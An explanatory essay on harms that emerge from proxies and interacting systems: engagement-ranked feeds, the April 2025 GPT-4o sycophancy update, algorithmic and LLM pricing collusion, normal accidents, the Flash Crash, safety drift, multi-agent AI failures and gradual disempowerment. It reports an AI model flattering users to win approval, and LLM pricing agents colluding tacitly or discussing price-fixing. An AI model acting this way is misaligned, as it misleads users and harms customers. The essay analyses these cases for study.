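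These accounts show how the feedback could work, but not how much harm it did. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming the ranking, and the parties were estimating their own behaviour. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, but the clashes over Catalan independence at the start of that period could explain the rise. A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed.

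Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Reducing the boost cut the spread of false content in early tests, and in spring 2020 the company reduced it for civic and health information. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the same proxy the change was meant to repair. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

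### What engagement ranking selects

Independent researchers have since examined a similar system, Twitter's ranked feed, which favoured posts the user was likely to respond to. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated these tweets in random order.

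The table gives the differences between the ranked and latest tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| What users rated | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
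| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But users said they wanted its political tweets less than those they would have seen in a simple list of recent posts. For political tweets, engagement was therefore a poor proxy for users' stated preferences.

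Asking people directly caused a different problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking the less hostile tweet higher when two were equally wanted avoided much of this. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to re-sort, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

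### Do feeds make people more hostile?

A feed can contain more anger without changing anyone's lasting opinions. Political scientists call hostility towards supporters of another party *affective polarisation*, and experiments have produced seemingly conflicting results on whether feeds increase it.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their affective polarisation did not change significantly. The study was large enough to detect an average shift of about 0.03 standard deviations. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment from the same election, in which researchers reduced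 posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did find an effect. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer before the 2024 election. A browser extension used a language model to check the posts in each person's feed for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others'.

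Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Compared with people whose feeds had not changed, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 points warmer, and those who saw more ended 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with three years or more of the long-term trend in American polarisation. The estimates are imprecise, and the increase in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment, so they could not tell whether the effect lasted.

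One reason for the difference is that the experiments changed different things. Putting the newest posts first on Facebook reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have offset one another. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility, and removed about 90% of them from the first group's feeds.

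Switching a ranking off may also fail to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, some already using a ranked feed and others a chronological one, to one of the two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 25 per cent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed.

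Turning the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. The feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was gone. This could help explain the null results from 2020, since those participants were already using ranked feeds when the experiment began. It can't fully explain them, because turning the ranked feed on or off didn't change affective polarisation on X.

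Another reason is that an experiment on individuals leaves out most of the feedback. If Facebook changes the feed of a few thousand people, no Polish party rewrites its posts, and the participants' friends go on reading and arguing as before. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 results, and it applies equally to their own. A commentary in Tech Policy Press adds that short-term changes in a product generally don't affect the results of surveys of stable attitudes.

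The experiments are therefore consistent with one another. Hostile posts have a small effect on feelings, and broad changes to a feed may not change those posts enough to matter. Nobody has measured what happens when every feed changes for years. That effect could be large, although the null results are not direct evidence that it is, or it could be small, since television, radio and party politics also contribute to polarisation.

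Platforms may be able to reduce hostility without losing much engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, though a larger study might detect a small loss. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Tucker, Willer and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people, across three platforms at once, for six months around the 2024 election. They report that the rankings reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. But participants reported more negative experiences on social media, and their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence did not change.

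### A platform of simulated users

A simulation can include feedback that an experiment on individuals leaves out. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 users, all played by a language model. Each user had a personality based on a respondent to an American election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

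Three familiar patterns appeared. Users overwhelmingly followed people from their own party. The researchers' index of separation averaged −0.84, meaning about 92 of every 100 links stayed within a party. A tenth of the users had at least three-quarters of all followers. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.11, and almost absent in one of the five runs.

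Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a ranking algorithm. But their basic platform had a simple one. Half of the posts a user saw came from strangers, and the platform favoured strangers' posts that others had reposted often. The first of their six remedies, which showed strangers' posts in chronological order, is a better test of their conclusion.

| Remedy | What improved | What stayed the same or got worse |
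|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | The most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203 | Parties stayed just as separate, and extreme users gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly | Separation and extreme users' influence did not change |
| Show more posts from the other party | Almost nothing | Users still responded mainly to their own side |
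| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Links within a party fell to about 87 in 100, and extreme users lost much of their advantage | A few high-scoring posts took more of the attention |
| Hide repost and follower counts | Almost nothing | Users reposted and followed slightly more |
| Hide users' biographies | Almost nothing | Separation and inequality hardly changed |

Ranking by popularity therefore caused much of the inequality in the model, because a post that had already done well got more chances to do well again. The separation between parties came from users' own choices rather than the ranking. Users mostly reposted and followed people like themselves, which also determined whose posts they saw next, and this was enough to divide the population, as in Schelling's neighbourhoods.

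The simulated users may be more predictable than real ones. A language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate what it has read about them, and Larooij and Törnberg warn against treating their findings as conclusive. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared a simulation of 13,835 users with an experiment on people, and found that adding news to a feed changed engagement in the same direction in both. This is somewhat reassuring, but predicting the direction of a change in engagement is much easier than predicting who will follow whom over thousands of steps.

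### ChatGPT learns to flatter

A proxy can also go wrong within days and under a single company's control. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, explains that training uses several reward signals to score each answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it.

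The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including changes to the model's memory of users and to its data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial individually. The company called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the button signal contributed.

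OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Its standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy.
- Its safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users.
- A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off. They had not been asked to look for flattery, and several worried more about its tone and style.

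The trial could not easily have caught the fault, because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to pass. The testers' unease was independent evidence, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

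By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let some volunteers try models early, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user ratings were good.

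The correction was quick because the fault was obvious and the old model was still available. Facebook took more than three years to start reducing its reward for comments on political posts more widely, and by then publishers and parties had built their methods around that reward. A chatbot that became slightly more flattering each month might also have been harder to correct, because users would not have noticed a sudden change.

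### Pricing software keeps prices high

A target can cause harm even when it measures exactly what its owner wants. For example, if a shop wants profit and tells its software to maximise it, the software will harm customers if it learns to avoid competing.

As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates its estimates based on what it earns. The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate, yet they learned to charge more than competing firms normally would.

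The pricing programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that day. The other seller's software responds with low prices for three days, and each seller earns 4 a day until both return to the high price. The seller that cut its price earns 27 over the four days, instead of the 40 it would have earned by keeping the price high. Each program learns from the other's reactions that price cuts reduce its earnings. The threat of retaliation keeps customers paying too much in this case, though the same kind of threat could keep rival AI developers careful.

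Real markets are more complicated, with more sellers, changing costs and customers who come and go. Assad and colleagues looked for the effect at German petrol stations. They didn't know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Profit margins rose after a station adopted the software, but only if it had local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only once both had adopted it. If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, a station with no competitors should have gained as well. The pattern therefore suggests that margins rose because competition weakened, although the researchers could not observe the software.

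Q-learning programs need a great deal of practice in a particular market, but language models may need very little because they already have general knowledge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, though no one had told them to collude. They kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war.

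In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. They divided the market, so each faced less competition in the products it concentrated on. The vending-machine models that Li and colleagues studied had exchanged emails about fixing prices, but these models divided the market without such messages.

Fish and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless phrases in a model's instructions could substantially change how far prices rose. A shop owner could therefore raise prices across a local market by rewording a prompt, without intending to or knowing why. An investigator who searched the instructions for a request to collude would find nothing and have to test how the software responds when a rival cuts its price.

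## Why do accidents happen when no single part is to blame?

Pricing programs can harm customers through the way they respond to each other, and accident researchers found a similar problem in industrial plants. In March 1979, more than half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, after several faults that would each have been easy to handle alone. The American sociologist Charles Perrow based a general theory on the accident in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

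The accident developed roughly like this:

1. The pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed, so no water got through.
2. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened. It should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.
3. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
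4. Steam bubbles made the instruments indicate too much water in the system. The operators cut back the emergency water supply, as their training told them to.

Someone who arrived about two hours later worked out what was wrong, which saved the rest of the core. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry he wrote after the book, Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. He calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from how the system is put together, not because it is common.

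### Complex interactions and tight coupling

Perrow sorted systems by two properties, the first of which is how their parts interact. Interactions are *complex* when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in the first can disturb the second. They are *linear* when parts affect one another in a planned and visible order, as on an assembly line.

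The other property is tight coupling, which means a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. In a tightly coupled plant, operators can't pause the process, change the order of its steps or substitute other supplies. A university is loosely coupled because a colleague can teach an absent lecturer's class, and a dean can postpone or reverse a bad decision.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
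|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: a failure spreads quickly, but engineers can understand it | Nuclear power station: failures combine unexpectedly and spread quickly |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: workers can see the fault and stop the line | University: surprises are common, but staff have time and substitutes |

Perrow thought that accidents were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, partly because nobody can foresee every combination of failures. A plant with 100 parts that can fail has 4,950 possible pairs of failures, 161,700 sets of three and about 3.9 million sets of four. Most of these combinations are harmless, but engineers can't study them all, and adding safety devices adds more parts that can fail. Tight coupling also leaves operators little time to work out what is happening.

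Perrow also thought that such a plant needs two conflicting kinds of control. Operators on the spot need to decide how to handle unexpected combinations of failures, because they can see the details, but tight coupling requires fast central control by people who can see the whole plant. He doubted that an organisation could do both, and concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign systems whose accidents could kill hundreds of people.

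The theory is difficult to test because an accident can be inevitable without happening by any particular date. If a plant runs safely for forty years, a defender can always reply that its accident has not happened yet. Comparing many plants is a fairer test. Perrow cites a 1999 study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker, which measured complexity and coupling and whose results supported his theory.

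Perrow also limited his theory to a minority of accidents. Most, even in risky systems, come from the failure of a single component and are preventable. He considers the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, clearly avoidable. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because a catastrophe also requires unfavorable wind and many people nearby who have had no warning.

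Perrow found another reason for caution in the year 2000, when many computers failed because they could not handle the new date. The failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. This weakens any argument that extrapolates directly from accidents in one plant or market to a global catastrophe.

### The Flash Crash minute by minute

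On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points in less than five minutes, then recovered almost all the loss in the next fifteen. No news explained either movement. The crash centred on the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint staff report that September. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) also examined the orders that never led to a trade. The timeline draws on all three sources and uses New York time.

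| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 pm | Prices have fallen all day, and there are fewer orders to buy than usual. |
| 2:32 | The fund company Waddell & Reed starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorb some of the sales. Other firms buy E-minis and sell shares, which passes the pressure on to the stock market. |
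| 2:41 to 2:45 | The high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had accumulated. The E-mini loses nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but end up holding only about 200 more. |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The exchange's software automatically stops E-mini trading for five seconds. |
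| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and begins to rise. |
| 2:46 to 3:00 | Some shares still swing wildly. Accenture falls from about $40 to one cent in three minutes, and is back near $40 a minute later. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its earlier price. |

Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

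Waddell & Reed's program was set to target sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived. This creates reinforcing feedback, in which falling prices cause more trading and more trading causes more sales.

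The exchange objected that Waddell & Reed accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest part of the fall, which weakens the idea that the fund alone drove the price down in those minutes. But the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and other traders had to hold or resell them.

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour and identified 16 high-frequency traders, who had accounted for about a third of trading volume on the previous three days. Together these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The relationship between their holdings and the price was the same during the crash as before it, although slower intermediaries did change their behaviour. The high-frequency traders' machines may therefore have been working normally. They usually sell soon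 after buying, which keeps a market moving on most days, but during the crash it meant that they did not keep the contracts they bought.

Aldrich and colleagues are less sure than many accounts that the five-second pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the same index had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The outdated prices may have frightened traders away, or the delay may only have been a result of heavy trading. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers suggestive evidence that traders who normally keep prices in line across different markets had stopped doing so. It is therefore hard to judge from this crash alone how well trading pauses work as a remedy.

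### How much did Navinder Sarao contribute?

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. His software displayed four to six very large sell orders a few price levels from the market and moved them whenever the price moved. This looked like heavy selling to other traders, and if they lowered their prices, he could buy cheaply.

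Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the CFTC (2016), he also admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. His false orders that day made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders, according to a court order that the CFTC (2016) summarised. He cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began.

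Aldrich and colleagues used data from 34 trading days to test whether such orders move prices. When sell orders for another 2,400 contracts, Sarao's typical quantity, appeared at the price levels he used, the price fell by an average of at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds. A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent, and the price fell about 500 basis points in the crash. The effect of the orders was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash.

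An average mostly from ordinary days could miss an effect that appears only when a market is close to collapse. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can now rule out that some trading programs monitored this kind of imbalance. They still think it very unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and say he could not have foreseen it.

Courts did not settle how far Sarao was to blame for the 2010 flash crash. The British judge who approved his extradition wrote that the causes could not "be laid wholly or mostly at Navinder Sarao's door", as quoted in Fortune's *Wall Street’s ‘Flash Crash’ Trader Will be Extradited to the U.S* (2016). The American judge who sentenced him in 2020 took the offence seriously but gave him only a year of home detention, citing his cooperation with investigators and his agreement to forfeit almost $13 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for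 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). The size of his contribution was still in dispute at that time, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*.

By the CFTC's count, Sarao used his software on more than 400 trading days, and only one of them had a flash crash. His orders alone were therefore not enough to cause one. They may have been one of several necessary conditions, or they may have made no difference. In either case the crash was emergent harm, because he was trying to profit from small price movements. But at least one person involved was cheating, so the crash is not a clear example of honest people producing a disaster.

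### How organisations drift toward the limit of safety

Markets can become fragile within hours, but an organisation may take years. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this slower process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured daily work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents become likely if it crosses the third.

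Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do their jobs so that they aren't overloaded. Both pressures move the work toward the third boundary, the limit of safe operation. People can see overspending in the accounts and feel overwork by the evening, but a shrinking safety margin may have no visible effect until it is gone.

Several layers of protection can hide the drift. Suppose a plant has three independent safety systems, each of which fails once in every 100 emergencies. All three would fail together once in a million emergencies. Then one team disconnects its system because of false alarms, and another postpones maintenance until its system fails one time in ten. All protection would now fail once in a thousand emergencies, a thousand times as often as before. With one emergency a year, the plant would still probably run for decades without an accident,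 and neither team might know what the other had done.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 fits this model well. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings.

1. *Cost.* NASA, the American space agency, flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986. More flights helped it to justify its budget but left less time for maintenance and testing, according to a passage quoted by Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.
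2. *Effort.* On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of the rings. Engineers found in tests that a ring would still seal with damage about three times as deep, and they accepted the risk. A new design would have taken much longer.
3. *Drift.* Erosion returned on later flights, and by 1985 gas had got past the first ring in a joint and damaged the second. Managers formally restricted further launches that summer because of the problem, then waived the restriction before each flight.
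4. *The boundary.* The forecast for the last launch was far colder than for any earlier one. Engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for at least 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

The evidence that cold contributed to ring damage was stronger than it looked that night. A presidential commission found that the rings were damaged in every launch below 61°F (16°C), but in only four of the 21 launches at or above that temperature. The engineers had focused on the flights with damage and left out the many warm flights without it, which made the pattern hard to see.

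In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed safety rules. She had expected to find, as many people believed, that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Each time engineers and managers saw a new sign of damage, they had found a technical reason to accept it, and the accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

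Perrow disagreed that *Challenger* belonged with accidents like Three Mile Island. He thought designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and could clearly have avoided the disaster. The dispute is partly about blame, since a series of reasonable-looking decisions can still include one that somebody should have refused to make. It also shows a weakness in Rasmussen's model, which gives no way to measure how close an organisation is to the boundary, so after an accident anyone can say that the organisation had crossed it.

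Drift recurred even though people knew about it. Foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank during launches for two decades before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. Managers said that safety came first, but Dulac and colleagues report that before the accident NASA had given shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to an important launch for the International Space Station.

Different groups can also drift apart. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and the helicopters were following an announced flight plan. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000), attributed it to *practical drift*, the slow separation of what people do from the written rules.

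The rules had to cover the dangerous moments when the groups depended closely on one another. On most days the groups did not depend on one another this closely, so each adapted the rules to its own work. Orders required fighters to check the area before other aircraft entered it, for example, but the helicopters regularly went in first. The fighter pilots believed they were the first to arrive that morning. Each group had relaxed some of the rules while assuming that the others still followed them, which did no harm until the groups suddenly had to rely on one another. Perrow notes that more than 1,000 flights had gone by without such a mistake.

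### High-reliability organisations

Some hazardous organisations seem to avoid such accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the electricity grid. They and the psychologist Karl Weick asked how people there could do dangerous work thousands of times with few serious accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations*.

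Their answer had four main parts. Leaders and staff agree that safety matters as much as performance. People study small errors before they become large ones. They keep backups of important equipment and have colleagues check one another's work. Finally, who has authority depends on the situation, which is a reply to Perrow, who doubted that central and local control could be combined. Officers on an aircraft carrier give orders as usual during quiet periods, but when aircraft are landing, a junior sailor who sees a problem can stop the operation.

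Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects much of this. She argues with Dulac and other colleagues that the Berkeley group studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. It is therefore loosely coupled, and its record supports Perrow. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 parts so critical that a failure could destroy it, and over 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems.

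Safety is also easier to prioritise when it doesn't conflict with other goals. An aircraft carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. A company that must deliver a product, or an agency that must justify its budget, faces a harder choice. Leveson and her co-authors add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate. They also point out that almost any surviving organisation would meet one of the group's definitions, which is based on how many times an organisation could have failed disastrously but did not.

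The political scientist Scott Sagan found better evidence for comparing the two schools in accidents and near misses in America's nuclear weapons system. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Training was often ineffective, and rivalries between parts of the military kept people from learning from mistakes.

Leveson, however, thinks Perrow is too pessimistic. In her view, he considered only one way to improve safety, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a dangerous material, simplify a design or separate parts that don't need to be connected. Nor do they need to foresee every cause of an accident. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink.

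Dulac and colleagues also point out that a system can cause an accident when none of its parts has failed. Reliable parts, which do what their designers specified, don't make a system safe if they do harm together. The Flash Crash is a good example if the trading programs were all following their instructions. Testing each program alone would not have revealed the danger.

Perrow also recommends simpler and less tightly coupled designs, and says that most systems have become safer this way, so the disagreement with him is smaller than it first appears. The remaining question is whether people will pay for such designs. Perrow describes Canadian reactors as reportedly safer but far less efficient than American ones. A company under competitive pressure may choose efficiency even when its engineers know how to build the safer plant.

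### When the parts are AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, and many now interact with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways in which groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but get in each other's way. In conflict, their goals are incompatible. In collusion, they cooperate when people want them to compete, as the pricing programs did.

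One experiment is a small version of a normal accident. Researchers trained language models on the driving rules of different countries and asked pairs of them to make way for an emergency vehicle. Models trained on different rules usually blocked the road because each moved aside in the direction its own rules required, so each would have passed a test of those rules. Models without this training rarely blocked the road.

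Harmful behaviour may also spread between agents. This seemed to happen among Li and colleagues' vending-machine models, which tended to answer hostile emails with hostility. These experiments show that interaction can produce failures that tests of individual models would miss. But the settings were simplified, the harm was small, and researchers could end the experiments at any time.

Claims about larger failures are mostly conjecture. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents two detailed scenarios. In one, AI agents that trade electricity follow one another's behaviour and make prices unstable, or learn to keep them high. In the other, agents in a welfare system come to score citizens although nobody designed a scoring system. Engineers can use such scenarios to decide what to test for, but the scenarios provide no evidence of how often the failures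 would happen.

Perrow's two properties give some reason to expect accidents in systems of AI agents. Agents can act much faster than people can check them, which makes coupling tighter. They can also communicate with almost any other agent in ordinary language, so designers can't list all the connections in advance as they could with the pipes in a power station.

Many agents may also run on the same few models and share blind spots. Suppose three agents check each dangerous action, and each misses one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, all three will still miss one in ten.

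Developers can counteract some of this by limiting which agents may communicate, using different models for different checks, and requiring a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible. They can also rehearse failures thousands of times in simulation, which nobody could do at Three Mile Island. But each approval takes time, and after a hundred uneventful ones a manager may decide the step is unnecessary. The pressures of cost and effort that Rasmussen described apply to AI companies too, and Barkett and colleagues (2026) extend Vaughan's argument about *Challenger* to them.

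Investigators may also find it harder to learn from an accident among agents. Kirilenko and colleagues could reconstruct the Flash Crash because every E-mini trade passed through one exchange, which recorded the accounts on both sides. Even with these records, researchers could not see the instructions in the trading programs, and they still disagree about the cause. Agents that deal with one another across many companies would usually leave no such single record.

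## Can gradual change alone end in catastrophe?

At Three Mile Island and during the Flash Crash, people could see that something had gone wrong before they knew why. Some researchers think humanity could lose control of its future without any such moment, because each transfer of work or judgement to AI would seem sensible at the time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is its best-known statement.

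*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might remain numerous and prosperous while losing any real influence over where civilisation is going. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining that influence. Such a case would not meet Arnscheidt and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe, which is the death of a tenth of humanity. Anyone who calls it a catastrophe is therefore judging how much self-government matters, as well as making a prediction.

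### The argument in five steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI removes much of this need by doing the same things better or more cheaply.
3. Competition rewards the companies, states and media that replace people soonest.
4. When people lose influence in one part of society, they find it harder to correct the others.
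5. The loss can become permanent.

The table shows how each step might work in the economy, culture and the state.

| Step | Economy | Culture | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions need people | Employers need workers, who can strike or leave | Songs and beliefs spread only if people make them and pass them on | Governments need taxes from wages, and soldiers who will obey |
| AI removes the need | Income goes to whoever owns the machines | AI writes the stories, chooses what people see and keeps them company | AI companies pay most of the tax, and software does the policing |
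| Competition rewards this | A firm that keeps its staff has higher costs | Whatever holds attention best crowds out the rest | A state that waits for human decisions falls behind its rivals |
| Correction weakens elsewhere | Rich companies influence laws and the news | People come to believe that AI ought to decide | New laws make it easier to replace people |
| The loss becomes permanent | Most people own too little to buy influence back | Few people can imagine living differently | Strikes and protests no longer threaten anyone |

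Kulveit and colleagues distinguish people's explicit control over institutions, through voting and buying for example, from the implicit influence people have because institutions can't work without them. Explicit control may depend on this implicit influence. A government that ignores an election it has lost risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse orders. If machines did the work and carried the weapons, people could go on voting, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

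The link between domains is meant to explain why people wouldn't simply vote for a remedy. Suppose a government wants to tax AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. If those companies already supply most of its revenue, they can threaten to leave. Voters learn about the proposal from news that AI systems write and select, and officials use the companies' own software to draft the law. People would have to fix one domain through the others, where they have also lost influence.

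*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this process starts in culture, because culture gives people the values with which they govern everything else. It also argues that the danger is already visible, claiming that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. The experiments on feeds support a much weaker claim, since they found only small effects or none they could detect.

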